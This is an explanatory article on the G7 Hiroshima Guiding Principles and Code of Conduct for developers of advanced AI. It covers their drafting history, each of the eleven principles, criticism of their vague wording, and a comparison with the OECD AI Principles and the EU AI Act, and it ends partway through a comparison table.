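# The G7 Hiroshima Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems

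## What are the Hiroshima Guiding Principles and how were they agreed?

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* (the Guiding Principles) are eleven voluntary principles for organizations that build the most advanced AI systems. G7 leaders published them on 30 October 2023, together with a longer Code of Conduct. The principles cover testing for risks before and after release, public reporting, sharing information about incidents, risk management, security, marking AI-generated content, safety research, socially useful applications, technical standards and training data.

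The G7 (Group of Seven) is a forum of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union also takes part. It cannot make law. Its leaders and ministers issue joint statements, which each government carries out in its own way. Japan held the yearly presidency in 2023 and hosted the summit in Hiroshima, so the G7's work on governing advanced AI is called the Hiroshima AI Process. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries that produces policy research and standards, supported the process by writing the study of generative AI that the ministers started from. The G7 presents the principles as building on the OECD's AI Principles of 2019. Since February 2025, the OECD has also run the reporting framework, in which organizations describe how they apply the Code of Conduct.

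### Scope and legal status

The G7 uses "advanced AI systems" to mean the most advanced foundation models (large models trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks) and generative AI systems (which produce text, images or other content). It set no threshold of computing power or ability, so each organization must judge whether its own system is advanced enough. The organization may be a company, a university, a charity or a public body.

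It is less clear who besides developers should follow the principles. The title names only developers, but the preamble refers to organizations "developing and using" such systems and extends the principles to all AI actors "when and as applicable". The Software & Information Industry Association, a US trade group, complained about this ambiguity in its comments on the draft (SIIA, 2023), since some duties suit a system's developer and others its deployer. The G7 kept the wording and dealt with the other actors in a separate document in December.

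The principles are voluntary, so no regulator enforces them and there is no penalty for ignoring them. In *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, Habuka and Socol de la Osa (2025) classify such non-binding guidelines as "soft law", which may help a company prevent harm if it follows them but cannot guarantee that it will. However, Schildkraut and Millar (2024) point out in *The Illusion of International Consensus* that the US Federal Trade Commission can punish deceptive business practices, and that this power potentially covers the safety commitments AI companies made to the White House in 2023. The same reasoning would seem to apply to a company that publicly committed to the Code of Conduct and then disregarded it, though Schildkraut and Millar do not make that claim.

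The Code of Conduct has the same eleven headings, with more detailed actions under each. In the *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023), the leaders "welcome" both texts but call on developers to commit only to the Code. The preamble of the Guiding Principles describes the Code as not yet written, although the two came out on the same day. The preamble also asks organizations to follow the principles "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches", so the G7 intended them to be provisional from the start.

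### From the Hiroshima summit to the October agreement

The G7 leaders started the process at their summit on 19–21 May 2023. According to Table.Media's *G7 agree on code of conduct for AI* (2023), they asked the relevant ministers to set up a G7 working group on generative AI and gave them until the end of the year. RTÉ reported at the time that the group was to cooperate with the OECD and the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), an international initiative.

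The idea of a code for companies also came from the EU and the United States. On 31 May Margrethe Vestager, a vice-president of the European Commission, announced that the two were drawing up a voluntary code. The Associated Press reported that it was meant to cover the period until the EU's AI legislation took effect, which could take up to three years. Schildkraut and Millar write that the plan was to draft the code jointly and then propose it to the G7. Science Business' *EU and US hatch transatlantic plan to rein in ChatGPT* reports that Vestager hoped to widen the group further by inviting partners such as India and Indonesia.

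Over the summer the OECD compiled its report on the risks and opportunities of generative AI, using input from the G7 working group. Members' main concerns included disinformation, intellectual property, privacy, fairness, security and safety. The G7 digital and tech ministers then published the first list of principles in their statement of 7 September 2023. It had ten items, which the ministers said the principles "could include". Nine of them reappeared in October in much the same form and order. The first changed more, from safety measures before deployment to managing risks across the whole life of a system. The September list also included environmental risks as a subject for research, but these had been dropped by October. None of the ten items concerned training data. The ministers said only that they would continue to consider copyright and data protection. The October draft added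 an eleventh principle, on data.

The G7 ministers agreed that draft for consultation, and the European Commission opened a survey on it on 13 October. Respondents had until 20 October, according to the law firm Covington (2023). The Commission wanted the answers to help define the EU's position within the G7, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on international AI guidelines*. On the survey form, preserved in the consultancy EY's response (2023), the Commission assured respondents that the principles would not affect the negotiations over the AI Act. The G7 leaders issued the final text ten days after the survey closed.

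Little is on record about what each government wanted. Schildkraut and Millar write that the EU "reportedly" sought a code that tracked the AI Act's requirements, and that the United States resisted. This is consistent with their domestic policies, as the EU was finishing a binding law with detailed duties while the United States relied on existing agencies and sector-specific statutes. Habuka and Socol de la Osa note that Canada had proposed a law covering all industries, whereas Japan and the United Kingdom leaned towards rules for single industries or for powerful foundation models. However, these three countries' domestic policies do not show what they asked for in the G7 talks. Table.Media adds that the members agreed on the Code while Volker Wissing, then Germany's digital minister, was visiting the United States to coordinate on AI.

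Schildkraut and Millar conclude that the members had no consensus on regulation beneath the high-level principles, citing a sentence in the Code that lets each jurisdiction implement the actions in its own way. The September statement had already provided for legal frameworks, voluntary commitments or a mixture of the two, so the ministers seem to have decided early to agree on what developers should do and to leave open how each government would get them to do it. Habuka and Socol de la Osa are more positive. They compared the members' national rules with the Code and found a "high degree of interoperability". These conclusions can both be true, because national rules can share the Code's aims and still leave a company with separate compliance work in each jurisdiction. Nothing in the G7 texts makes compliance in one country count in another.

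### What changed between the draft and the final text

A comparison with the G7's *International Draft Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI systems* shows that the members edited the preamble and almost every principle in October. The leaders gave no reasons for the edits in their statement. SIIA, an industry group, sent its requests in a letter to the US Departments of State and Commerce on 24 October. Some, but not all, of the edits resemble those requests, and no source links any of them to the letter.

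The draft covered "advanced AI systems, such as foundation models and generative AI", which could include nearly any foundation model. The final text narrowed the scope to "the most advanced" systems, including the most advanced foundation models. Smaller or older models probably fall outside it, but the text sets no threshold, so the exact boundary is unclear. SIIA had asked for a tighter limit, taken from the White House commitments, that would cover only generative models more powerful overall than the current industry frontier.

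The draft said organizations should not develop or deploy systems that "violate human rights", undermine democratic values, facilitate terrorism or cause various other harms. In the final version, the G7 deleted the words about violating human rights and wrote that organizations should not develop or deploy systems "in a way that undermines democratic values", followed by the rest of the old list, which left the sentence ungrammatical. The new opening shifts attention from the kind of system to the organization's conduct, which is easier to defend for a general-purpose tool that people can use for good or bad ends. SIIA had made that argument about the draft, using the example of a hammer. The final sentence still treats systems that pose "substantial risks" to human rights as unacceptable. A developer can no longer point to a separate item on violations, but the practical loss looks small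 because it is hard to think of a system that violates human rights without also putting them at substantial risk.

The G7 added "where technically feasible" to the heading of **Principle 7**, on marking AI-generated content, and repeated the condition in the explanation. A developer that finds no reliable way to mark a type of content can now leave it unmarked and still follow the principle. SIIA had argued that existing technology could not reliably identify AI-written text, and wanted the principle to concentrate on images, audio and video. The final text has the general condition but does not list those types of content. The G7 also loosened a privacy restriction. In the draft, the watermark or provenance data (information attached to content that shows which service or model made it) was to identify the service or model "without including user information". In the final text it "need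 not include" such information, so the developer can decide whether to include it.

The members rewrote **Principle 11, on data,** the most. The draft heading called for "data input controls and audits", and the explanation asked organizations to commit to safeguards, particularly before and during training, for personal data, works under copyright or other intellectual property rights, and data that could give a model harmful capabilities. The final heading calls for "measures and protections" for personal data and intellectual property, but the explanation no longer contains a specific safeguard for either. It merely encourages organizations to manage data quality so as to reduce harmful bias. The final version also drops audits and the only passage that linked training data to dangerous capabilities. Both versions say that organizations should support appropriate transparency about training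 datasets and comply with the applicable law. The final version moves some way toward a request from SIIA, which had asked the G7 to replace the safeguards with a statement about complying with existing copyright law because American courts were still deciding whether training on protected works is lawful.

The remaining edits are smaller, and several of them strengthen the text.

| Place | October draft | Final text | Effect |
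|---|---|---|---|
| Preamble | States must "ensure" respect for human rights | States must "promote" it | Weaker wording for governments themselves |
| Principle 1 | Testing aims at "robustness", safety and security | "Trustworthiness" replaces "robustness" | A broader and vaguer goal |
| Principle 2 | Monitoring "as and when appropriate" | Adds "commensurate to the level of risk" | Less effort for low-risk systems |
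| Principle 3 | Reports clear enough for deployers and users to interpret outputs | Adds "as appropriate and relevant"; heading adds accountability as a goal | More discretion, but a stated purpose |
| Principle 4 | Sharing of information on risks, capabilities and attempts to evade safeguards | Adds evaluation reports | Wider sharing |
| Principle 5 | Processes to mitigate risks throughout the lifecycle | Adds "where feasible" | Room for exceptions |
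| Principle 6 | Security for model weights, algorithms and servers | Adds datasets | Wider protection |
| Principle 8 | Research on safety and security | Adds "trust" | Little practical difference |

The members did not add the explicit exception for privacy law and contractual obligations that SIIA had wanted in principle 4. They also kept independent external testing in principle 1, where SIIA had asked them to clarify that such testing was not the default for every advanced system.

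### The December framework and the twelfth principle

On 1 December 2023 the G7 ministers met again, online, and adopted the Hiroshima AI Process Comprehensive Policy Framework. Their statement lists its four parts: the OECD report, the guiding principles, the Code of Conduct, and joint projects on subjects such as disinformation. The leaders then endorsed the framework (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *The HAIP Reporting Framework*). *Hiroshima AI Process*, by the advocacy group Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), dates the leaders' statement to 6 December.

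Along with the joint projects, the G7 added the *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for All AI Actors*, which extends the list to those who deploy, provide or use advanced AI. It repeats the eleven headings without their explanations, applies them "when and as relevant and appropriate", and acknowledges that only developers can carry out some elements. For instance, a hospital that uses a chatbot cannot secure the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) if it has no access to them, but it can watch for errors and report them. The G7 did not specify which principles apply to which actors, so each actor has to decide which ones fit its role. The ministers added that users of open-source advanced AI are not exempt.

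Under a twelfth principle, all actors should promote trustworthy and responsible use of advanced AI. They should look for ways to improve their own and, where appropriate, other people's digital literacy and awareness, including awareness of how advanced AI can worsen the spread of disinformation. The G7 also encourages them to share information about emerging risks and vulnerabilities.

### First reactions and the Friends Group

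The European Commission presented the October agreement as an international complement to its own binding law. In its *Commission Welcomes G7 Leaders' Agreement on Guiding Principles* (2023), President Ursula von der Leyen called the potential benefits of AI "huge" and warned that its acceleration also brought new challenges. Companies' support was slower to become public. Sifted's *G7 countries agree voluntary AI code of conduct* (2023) noted on 30 October that the G7 had not released a list of signatories. A month later, the ministers welcomed organizations that had already declared support for the Code but did not name them. They planned a website to list those that committed to it. SIIA had praised the attempt to align policy internationally while asking for changes.

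Civil society groups wanted the principles to go further. Connected by Data, a British campaign group, used the October survey to propose an extra principle on involving affected communities in the governance and oversight of AI, as Davies explains in *Response to EC Consultation on Draft G7 Guiding Principles*. The final list contains no such principle. CAIDP later called the Hiroshima AI Process "critical progress", but in June 2025 it urged the G7 to turn the principles into enforceable law, arguing that voluntary commitments could not provide the legal clarity needed to protect human rights.

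On 2 May 2024 Japan's prime minister, Fumio Kishida, launched the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, a voluntary group of countries that support the "spirit" of the process. It began with 49 countries and regions, most of them OECD members. Kenya, Nigeria, Brunei, Israel, Cambodia and Viet Nam joined later that year, according to *News & Updates* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. By October 2025 the group had 57 countries and one region, and the ministry's *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting* (2026) lists 66 countries and regions as of March 2026.

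Companies and international organizations can join a parallel Partners' Community, which grew from 16 founding members in February 2025 to 38 in March 2026. Its members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, the World Bank and CAIDP. Members of either body declare their support but are not obliged to legislate or to apply the Code. The Action Plan that the Friends Group announced at its Tokyo meeting in March 2026 is also non-binding. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) describes it as a set of voluntary actions for the following year.

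## What does each of the eleven principles ask of AI developers?

The eleven principles range from specific security measures to broad goals for AI. Most apply mainly at one stage of a system's life, although the G7 did not list them in that order. Principles 1, 6 and 11 cover work that a developer largely does before release, principles 3, 5 and 7 cover what it publishes or builds in at release, and principles 2 and 4 cover what it does afterwards. Principles 8, 9 and 10 concern an organization's wider priorities. The G7 asks developers to follow all eleven under a risk-based approach, matching the effort they put into a safeguard to the size of the risk.

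The strength of a request in the principles and in the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* depends mostly on its verb. In most places organizations "should" do something, in others the G7 encourages them to, and in a few places in the Code they "commit" to it.

### Before release: principles 1, 6 and 11

Under Principle 1, developers should find and reduce risks throughout development. They should test their systems themselves and have independent outsiders test them, using several methods, such as red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail or cause harm. Developers should then deal with the problems they find, so that the system does not pose "unreasonable risks". They should also try to make their work traceable, which in practice means keeping records of the datasets, processes and decisions behind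 the system.

In the Code, the G7 asks for tests in secure environments at several points, particularly before deployment, and for technical documentation that developers update regularly. It also lists seven areas of risk:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, such as a system that makes it easier for non-state groups to develop weapons
- offensive cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in software
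- risks to health and safety, including from systems that control physical equipment or interfere with critical infrastructure
- models that copy themselves or train other models
- risks to individuals, communities and society, such as bias, discrimination and breaches of privacy law
- threats to democratic values and human rights, including disinformation
- chain reactions from a single event that could affect up to a whole city, field of activity or community

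Organizations that endorse the Code "commit to devote attention" to these risks "as appropriate". "Commit" is a strong verb, but a developer could devote attention to a risk by discussing it and deciding not to test for it. The request for independent external testing is firmer because it has no such qualifier, but the G7 does not specify who counts as independent, how much access the testers need or how long they should have. Davies, commenting on the draft for Connected by Data, wanted principle 1 to mention established human rights impact assessments and consultation with affected communities. The matching part of the Code includes neither.

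Under principle 6, developers should invest in physical security, cybersecurity and safeguards against insider threats, such as an employee who steals a model. The G7 suggests protecting model weights, algorithms, servers and datasets. The weights are especially sensitive because anyone who copies them can run the model outside the developer's control.

The Code is more specific about security than about almost anything else. Developers should assess their cybersecurity risks, keep model weights in a suitably secure environment with limited access, and run a program to detect insider threats. They also commit to having a process for managing vulnerabilities and to reviewing their security regularly. An auditor could check whether these measures exist but would find it harder to judge whether they are good enough. For insider threats, the G7 bases the standard on how well a developer protects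 its most valuable trade secrets, so a company that protects them poorly has a low standard to meet. The Code is meant to prevent "unsanctioned release" of weights, which suggests that a developer may still publish its weights on purpose.

Principle 11, on data, is worded much more softly, since the G7 only encourages developers to manage data quality. In the Code, the G7 suggests training techniques that protect privacy, as well as testing and fine-tuning (extra training that adjusts a finished model) to stop systems from revealing confidential data. It also encourages safeguards for privacy and intellectual property, including copyrighted works, which partly restores what it cut from the principle after the October draft. The Code is weaker than the Guiding Principles on transparency, however. The Guiding Principles include a sentence supporting appropriate transparency about training datasets,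 while the Code lists transparency only as one of several measures that developers "could" take.

The firmest sentence under principle 11 is that organizations should comply with the law, which they are already required to do. The legal scholar Sanchez-Graells, in *G7 Guiding Principles and Code of Conduct on Artificial Intelligence*, calls this sentence an apparent afterthought and argues that it should have been the starting point. He thinks the G7 states should have presented data protection and intellectual property as hard obligations and renewed their own commitment to enforce them.

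### At release: principles 3, 5 and 7

Principle 3 concerns public information about a particular system. Developers should report what the system can do, where it falls short, and which uses are appropriate or inappropriate. They should publish a transparency report with "meaningful information" for every significant new release, and write it clearly enough for the businesses and people who use the system to interpret its output. The Code lists four kinds of content for these reports:

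- details of the evaluations for safety, security and societal risks, and for risks to human rights
- the system's capacities, and any significant limitations that affect where people should use it
- an assessment of its effects on safety and society, such as bias, discrimination and threats to privacy
- the results of red-teaming that tested whether the system was fit to leave the development stage

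Developers should also keep the reports up to date. Sanchez-Graells thinks that most of the value in the two G7 texts comes from details like this list and the seven risk areas. *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (2024), which compares government policies on disclosure, finds 12 transparency requirements in the Code, against 9 in Canada's voluntary code and 30 in the EU AI Act. However, the G7 introduces the four kinds of content with "for example", so it is doubtful that any of them is strictly required. Habuka and Socol de la Osa want the G7 to go further and agree on a standard format, so that companies would disclose the same things in every country. Davies had instead wanted developers to verify that users understood a system's limits before any liability for misuse passed to them.

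Principle 5 applies to the whole organization, which should adopt, publish and carry out policies for governing AI and managing risk. Where appropriate, it should also disclose privacy policies that cover personal data, user prompts and the system's outputs. In the Code, the G7 adds that organizations should update their risk management policies regularly and train staff in their duties. The wording is fairly firm, since the G7 "expects" organizations to establish and disclose their governance policies. Anyone can check whether a company has published a policy, but the company decides what goes into it, so it could set no fixed limits on risk and still comply with principle 5.

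Principle 7 is meant to help people recognize AI-generated content. It covers three measures, in progressively weaker wording. Where appropriate and technically feasible, developers should attach provenance data to content, for instance through a watermark, a signal embedded in the content that software can detect. The data should identify the service or model but need not identify the user. Developers should also "endeavor" to build tools that let people check whether content came from the developer's system. Finally, the G7 encourages labels or disclaimers, "where possible and appropriate", so that people know when they are interacting with AI. The Code adds little beyond a request to collaborate and invest in research on these techniques.

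The labels have the weakest wording, which is odd because telling users they are talking to a chatbot is technically much easier than watermarking text. Davies proposed making labels the default and listing the exceptions, such as some uses in policing or national security. That would have kept some flexibility while making unexplained omissions easy to spot.

### After release: principles 2 and 4

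Under principle 2, developers should keep monitoring a system after release for vulnerabilities, incidents, new risks and misuse, and take "appropriate action" when they find them. The effort should again fit the level of risk. The G7 also encourages developers to keep records of reported incidents and to "consider, for example," making it easier for users and other outsiders to find and report flaws. The Code lists bounties (payments to people who find a flaw and report it responsibly), contests and prizes only as examples of how to do this.

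Sanchez-Graells argues that principles 1, 2 and 5 form a single principle about managing risk throughout a system's life, with principle 2 extending principle 1 past release. The principles overlap somewhat, but keeping principle 2 separate makes it harder for a developer to treat safety as finished once a product is on the market. This matters because some misuse only becomes visible when many people have access.

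Under Principle 4, developers should work towards sharing information with one another and with governments, civil society and academia. The G7 lists evaluation reports, security and safety risks, dangerous capabilities (intended or not) and attempts to get around safeguards. For example, a developer that discovers a way to trick its model into giving weapons advice could warn competitors whose models may have the same weakness. In the Code, the G7 asks organizations to set up or join bodies that develop shared standards and practices, and to pass relevant information to the public and, as appropriate, to the authorities. It adds that reporting should protect intellectual property.

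The heading of principle 4 is weak. Davies objected that organizations should commit to sharing information instead of just working towards it, and he wanted principle 2 to require public disclosure of incidents. The G7 accepted neither request. It also did not define an incident or name anyone to receive the reports, so two companies could apply different standards and both believe they were following the principle. Habuka and Socol de la Osa recommend a clear common format for sharing incidents. Sanchez-Graells suggests that the principle may be a placeholder for a later mechanism, perhaps modeled on those in aviation or cybersecurity.

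### Wider aims: principles 8, 9 and 10

Principle 8 asks developers to prioritize research that reduces societal, safety and security risks, and investment in tools that do the same. In the Code they "commit" to this, and the G7 names subjects such as democratic values, children and vulnerable groups, privacy, harmful bias and disinformation. The Code also lists environmental and climate impacts, which the principle omits, among the risks to manage. The commitment has no minimum for money, staff or computing power, so a very small research program might be enough. Sanchez-Graells doubts that principle 8 adds much to principle 1 except the Code's encouragement to share research and best practices.

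Under principle 9, developers should prioritize systems that address the world's greatest challenges, notably the climate crisis, global health and education. The G7 links this priority to the Sustainable Development Goals, the United Nations' targets for 2030. Developers should also support digital literacy. Under the Code, they should also work with civil society and community groups to choose which problems to address.

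Critics have been harder on this principle than most others. Sanchez-Graells calls it the sort of "purely political aspiration" that the G7 might have done better to leave out. He expects most generative AI developers to struggle to show they follow it, unless they can simply answer that their systems are general-purpose. Davies warned of "ethical offsets", in which a company uses good work in one area to justify harm in another. He would have preferred developers to make AI resources and skills available to institutions already working on these problems. The risk of offsets seems real, because the G7 texts don't prevent a company from answering questions about safety by pointing to its work on medicine.

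Principle 10 encourages developers to help write international technical standards and, where appropriate, to use them. The Code lists possible subjects, including testing methods, cybersecurity, public reporting and ways to distinguish AI-generated content. Many large companies have commercial reasons to take part in standards work anyway. Sanchez-Graells warns that standards written largely by industry could settle questions that governments left open. The danger is greater because many terms in the other principles are undefined, and technical standards are one of the few places where someone might define them.

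### One imagined release

Suppose a company that has announced it follows the Code is about to release a model that can write software and operate a web browser. To apply principle 1, its staff would test the model for the seven risks, and the company would hire an outside firm to red-team it. If the testers found that the model helps people break into poorly secured websites, the company would train it to refuse such requests and test it again. By the release date, the company would have test results, a list of fixes, and records of the data and decisions behind the model.

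The developer could also leave out a good deal. It could decide that self-replication tests were not "appropriate" for this model. It could give the outside firm only one week with a restricted version. If the fix worked only some of the time, it could still release the model by judging that the remaining risk was not "unreasonable".

For principle 3, the company would publish a transparency report covering the four kinds of content in the Code. A careful company would explain which tests it ran, how the model performed and which attacks still worked, but a less careful one could state only that experts had red-teamed the model with satisfactory results, and call this meaningful information. It could also avoid the report by deciding that the release was not significant.

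In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without the safety report that normally accompanied its models. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that this was because "GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model" (reproduced in AllSides, 2025). According to CyberScoop, the security company SplxAI then tested the model and found it three times more likely than its predecessor to bypass safeguards and allow intentional misuse. OpenAI was not interpreting the G7 text, but a developer could use the same argument under principle 3, which applies only to "significant" releases of "advanced" systems and defines neither word.

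After the imagined release, principle 2 would have the company monitor how people use the model. The company might set up a reporting form, keep a log of incidents and pay a bounty for serious flaws. If a user reported a prompt that reliably got past the safeguards, the company would need to act on the report, but principle 2 would not require it to publish the incident or pay the user. It could also take months to fix the problem if it considered that timing appropriate to the risk.

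The company could do all this and still claim to comply. It would be making that claim on its own account, because companies have not signed on to the Code in the way they signed some national commitments, as *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) points out. But a company would find the claim hard to defend, even under a generous reading, if it used no outside testers, published nothing about a flagship model or ignored reports of misuse.

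### Is the wording too vague?

Much of the criticism concerns how much the principles leave to developers' discretion. If a developer alone judges what to do "where appropriate", it can present any omission as a reasonable judgment, and outsiders cannot say in advance what would count as a breach. The general instruction to act "commensurate to the risks" has the same problem. Sanchez-Graells notes that the G7 provides no method for assessing risks or sorting them into levels, so two developers with similar models could reach different conclusions about how much testing they need. Habuka and Socol de la Osa support the Code's aims but write that its "lack of specificity" limits its practical use, citing the unclear scope of "advanced AI systems" as one example.

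Organizations that tested a draft of the OECD's questionnaire in 2024 reacted similarly. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued report on the pilot phase*, they praised the Code for covering critical areas of AI development and risk management, but wanted the questionnaire to explain key terms.

*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) also offers some indirect evidence about which risks companies pick when they have the choice. It examined public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies. Among those that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination as a risk, but only 15% acknowledged misalignment (AI systems acting against human goals or values). The study did not measure compliance with the Code, and it left out several leading developers that were not publicly listed. Still, it suggests that companies with a duty to consider risks "as appropriate"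 may give the less familiar ones little attention.

Defenders reply that the flexibility is deliberate. The G7 members have different legal systems, and a detailed text might have suited only some of them. Ema, Kudo and colleagues (2026), in *Japan's Hiroshima AI Process*, describe the process as a "third way" between the EU's binding law and the market-driven approach of the United States, and argue that democracies other than the dominant powers can adopt it too. The technology also changes quickly, and Habuka and Socol de la Osa think the G7 probably avoided a rigid definition of advanced AI so that the text could adapt to future systems. They add that a non-binding text can still have practical effects, because companies may refer to it in contracts and courts may consider it when deciding who is liable for harm.

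Organizations also differ, so a university lab and a large technology company cannot follow identical procedures. Bogen and colleagues found the same trade-off in the OECD's reporting framework, where open-ended questions let very different organizations take part but made the answers hard to compare.

This is a good defense of some of the vague wording. A threshold of computing power written in 2023 might well have become outdated, and the best way to test a model for cyber capabilities changes as models improve. The defense is weaker for procedural rules, which don't require predictions about the technology. The G7 could have made the four kinds of report content a minimum for every release, or asked developers to explain publicly why they had skipped a test. Both texts are also "living documents" that the G7 can revise, so a specific rule would not have been permanent.

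### What the G7 left out

The G7 set no risk thresholds (levels of danger above which a developer must add safeguards or stop) and no deadlines for fixing a flaw, reporting an incident or publishing a transparency report. It also never described a situation in which a developer should stop developing a model. A company that found a severe risk would have to "mitigate" it, but would get no guidance on what to do if the mitigation failed.

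A voluntary international text can include such a condition. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, 16 companies, among them OpenAI, South Korea's Naver and China's Zhipu.ai, agreed to publish frameworks stating when severe risks would be intolerable. According to the UK government, they also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep risks below their thresholds. The companies set the thresholds themselves, which leaves them considerable discretion too. But they have to name a limit in advance, and outsiders can later compare it with what they did.

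The eleven principles offer little to people harmed by an AI system. Habuka and Socol de la Osa propose adding ways for those people to get an explanation, challenge a decision or seek compensation. They also suggest certification for high-risk systems, regular audits and special rules for governments that use AI.

The preamble comes closest to a prohibition in its list of unacceptable conduct, which includes facilitating terrorism and posing substantial risks to safety. In the Guiding Principles, the G7 rules out systems that "enable criminal misuse", while in the Code it rules out those that "promote" it. The difference could matter a great deal, since criminals can misuse almost any capable model but few developers encourage them to. Sanchez-Graells regards the preamble's declarations as very general and doubts that they go much beyond existing commitments. The G7 provides no test for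 when a risk is substantial and no procedure for withdrawing a system that poses one.

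## How do they differ from the OECD AI Principles and the EU AI Act?

The Guiding Principles build on the OECD AI Principles and are more specific. They are far weaker than the EU AI Act, which the European Commission can enforce with fines. The three texts share many aims, including safety, transparency and accountability. They differ mainly in who has to act and in the consequences of failing to do so.

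### The OECD AI Principles

The OECD's member governments adopted the AI Principles in May 2019 as part of a formal recommendation and revised them in May 2024. Five of the principles are values for everyone who develops or operates AI:

- inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being
- respect for the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy
- transparency and explainability, so that people know when they are dealing with AI and can challenge a result that harms them
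- robustness, security and safety throughout a system's life
- accountability for how a system works

The other five OECD principles are recommendations for governments to invest in AI research, build up the data, computing and other resources that AI depends on, create policies that support trustworthy AI and are compatible across borders, prepare workers for changes in the labor market, and cooperate internationally.

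The OECD's five values do not specify what a developer should test or whom to warn. Habuka and Socol de la Osa describe this lack of detail as a general problem with the AI principles of the late 2010s, and count the G7's Code of Conduct among the attempts to turn them into practical guidance. For instance, the OECD wants systems to be secure, while the G7 lists model weights, servers and insider threats. The G7 adds requests for provenance data on AI-generated content and a public report on every significant release. It also asks developers to share information about incidents and dangerous capabilities, a request with no specific counterpart in the OECD text.

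The OECD AI Principles cover jobs and a person's ability to challenge an AI system's output, which the G7 Guiding Principles do not mention. The OECD's 2024 revision also added a call for ways to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm. The G7's 2023 texts lack such a provision, a notable gap in guidance for the most powerful systems.

Neither the OECD recommendation nor the G7 Guiding Principles are legally binding, but governments that adhere to the OECD recommendation make a political commitment to carry it out. It had 47 adherents, including the EU, when it was revised in 2024. Only the G7 members and the EU agreed to the Guiding Principles, and the larger Friends Group has not committed to applying them.

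### The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models

The AI Act came into force in August 2024. The part closest to the G7 text covers general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The duties fall on the provider, usually the company that developed the model and put it on the EU market under its own name, and they apply to companies based outside the EU too. As a rough test, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if it can generate language, images or video and its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Every provider must:

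- keep technical documentation on the model's design, training, data, computing power and energy use, and give it to the AI Office (the Commission's supervisory body for these models) on request
- explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that build products on it
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respect for rights holders who opt out
- publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used for training

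Providers of free and open-source models can be exempt from the first two duties, but not if the model poses systemic risk, a risk of large-scale harm from the abilities of the most capable models. The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times the first figure. The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks. The provider can argue that its model is less capable than would be expected from its training compute, but the Commission decides, and can also designate models below the threshold. The G7 text instead leaves each developer to judge whether its system is "advanced".

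Providers of these models have four further duties, listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*. They must evaluate the model with standardized, state-of-the-art methods, including documented adversarial testing (much the same as red-teaming). They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists risks similar to those in the G7 Code, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyber offense, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI.

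Separate transparency rules cover finished AI systems. Chatbots must tell users they are dealing with AI, deepfakes must be labeled, and AI-generated content must carry marks that software can read. By August 2026, more than 180 organizations had signed a voluntary code on how to do this.

The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose models turns the providers' duties into detailed measures. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, though the last applies only to models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. The G7 Code of Conduct has no such legal duty behind it. Signing the EU code does not automatically make a company compliant in the eyes of the law, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) notes that such codes have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption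 of conformity.

That regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, partly because technical standards were late, but did not change the duties of general-purpose model providers. The relevant dates are now:

- **2 August 2025:** the duties for providers of general-purpose models began to apply.
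- **2 August 2026:** the Commission gained the power to enforce them, and the transparency rules for AI systems took effect.
- **2 December 2026:** the requirement for machine-readable marks extended to generative systems that were on the market before August 2026.
- **2 August 2027:** models that were on the market before August 2025 must comply.

According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026), the Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* points out that the 3% maximum is lower than those in the EU's laws on online platforms (6%) and data protection (4%). But the Commission imposes these fines itself, which avoids the uneven enforcement that 27 national authorities have produced in data protection.

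The European Commission's investigative powers may matter more than the fines. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can demand access to a model's weights, source code, and anything else available to the provider's own employees, whereas the G7 cannot require a company to hand over any documents. In urgent cases, the Commission can also keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

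### The two texts side by side

In the table, "stricter" means that EU law imposes a binding duty that leaves the developer less discretion. The EU rules listed for principles 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6 apply only to models with systemic risk.

| G7 principle | Closest EU rule | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Find and reduce risks | Standardized evaluation, adversarial testing, risk mitigation | Stricter, but Article 55 does not require outside testers |
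| 2. Monitor after release | Assessing risks from use; tracking serious incidents | Stricter |
| 3. Report publicly on systems | Documentation for the AI Office and for companies using the model | Stricter on documentation, weaker on publication |
| 4. Share information | Serious-incident reports to the AI Office | Stricter on telling the regulator; no equivalent for telling other developers |
| 5. Publish governance policies | Duty to assess and mitigate risks, with details in the Code of Practice | Similar, but weaker on publication |
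| 6. Invest in security | Adequate cybersecurity for the model and its infrastructure | Similar, but binding |
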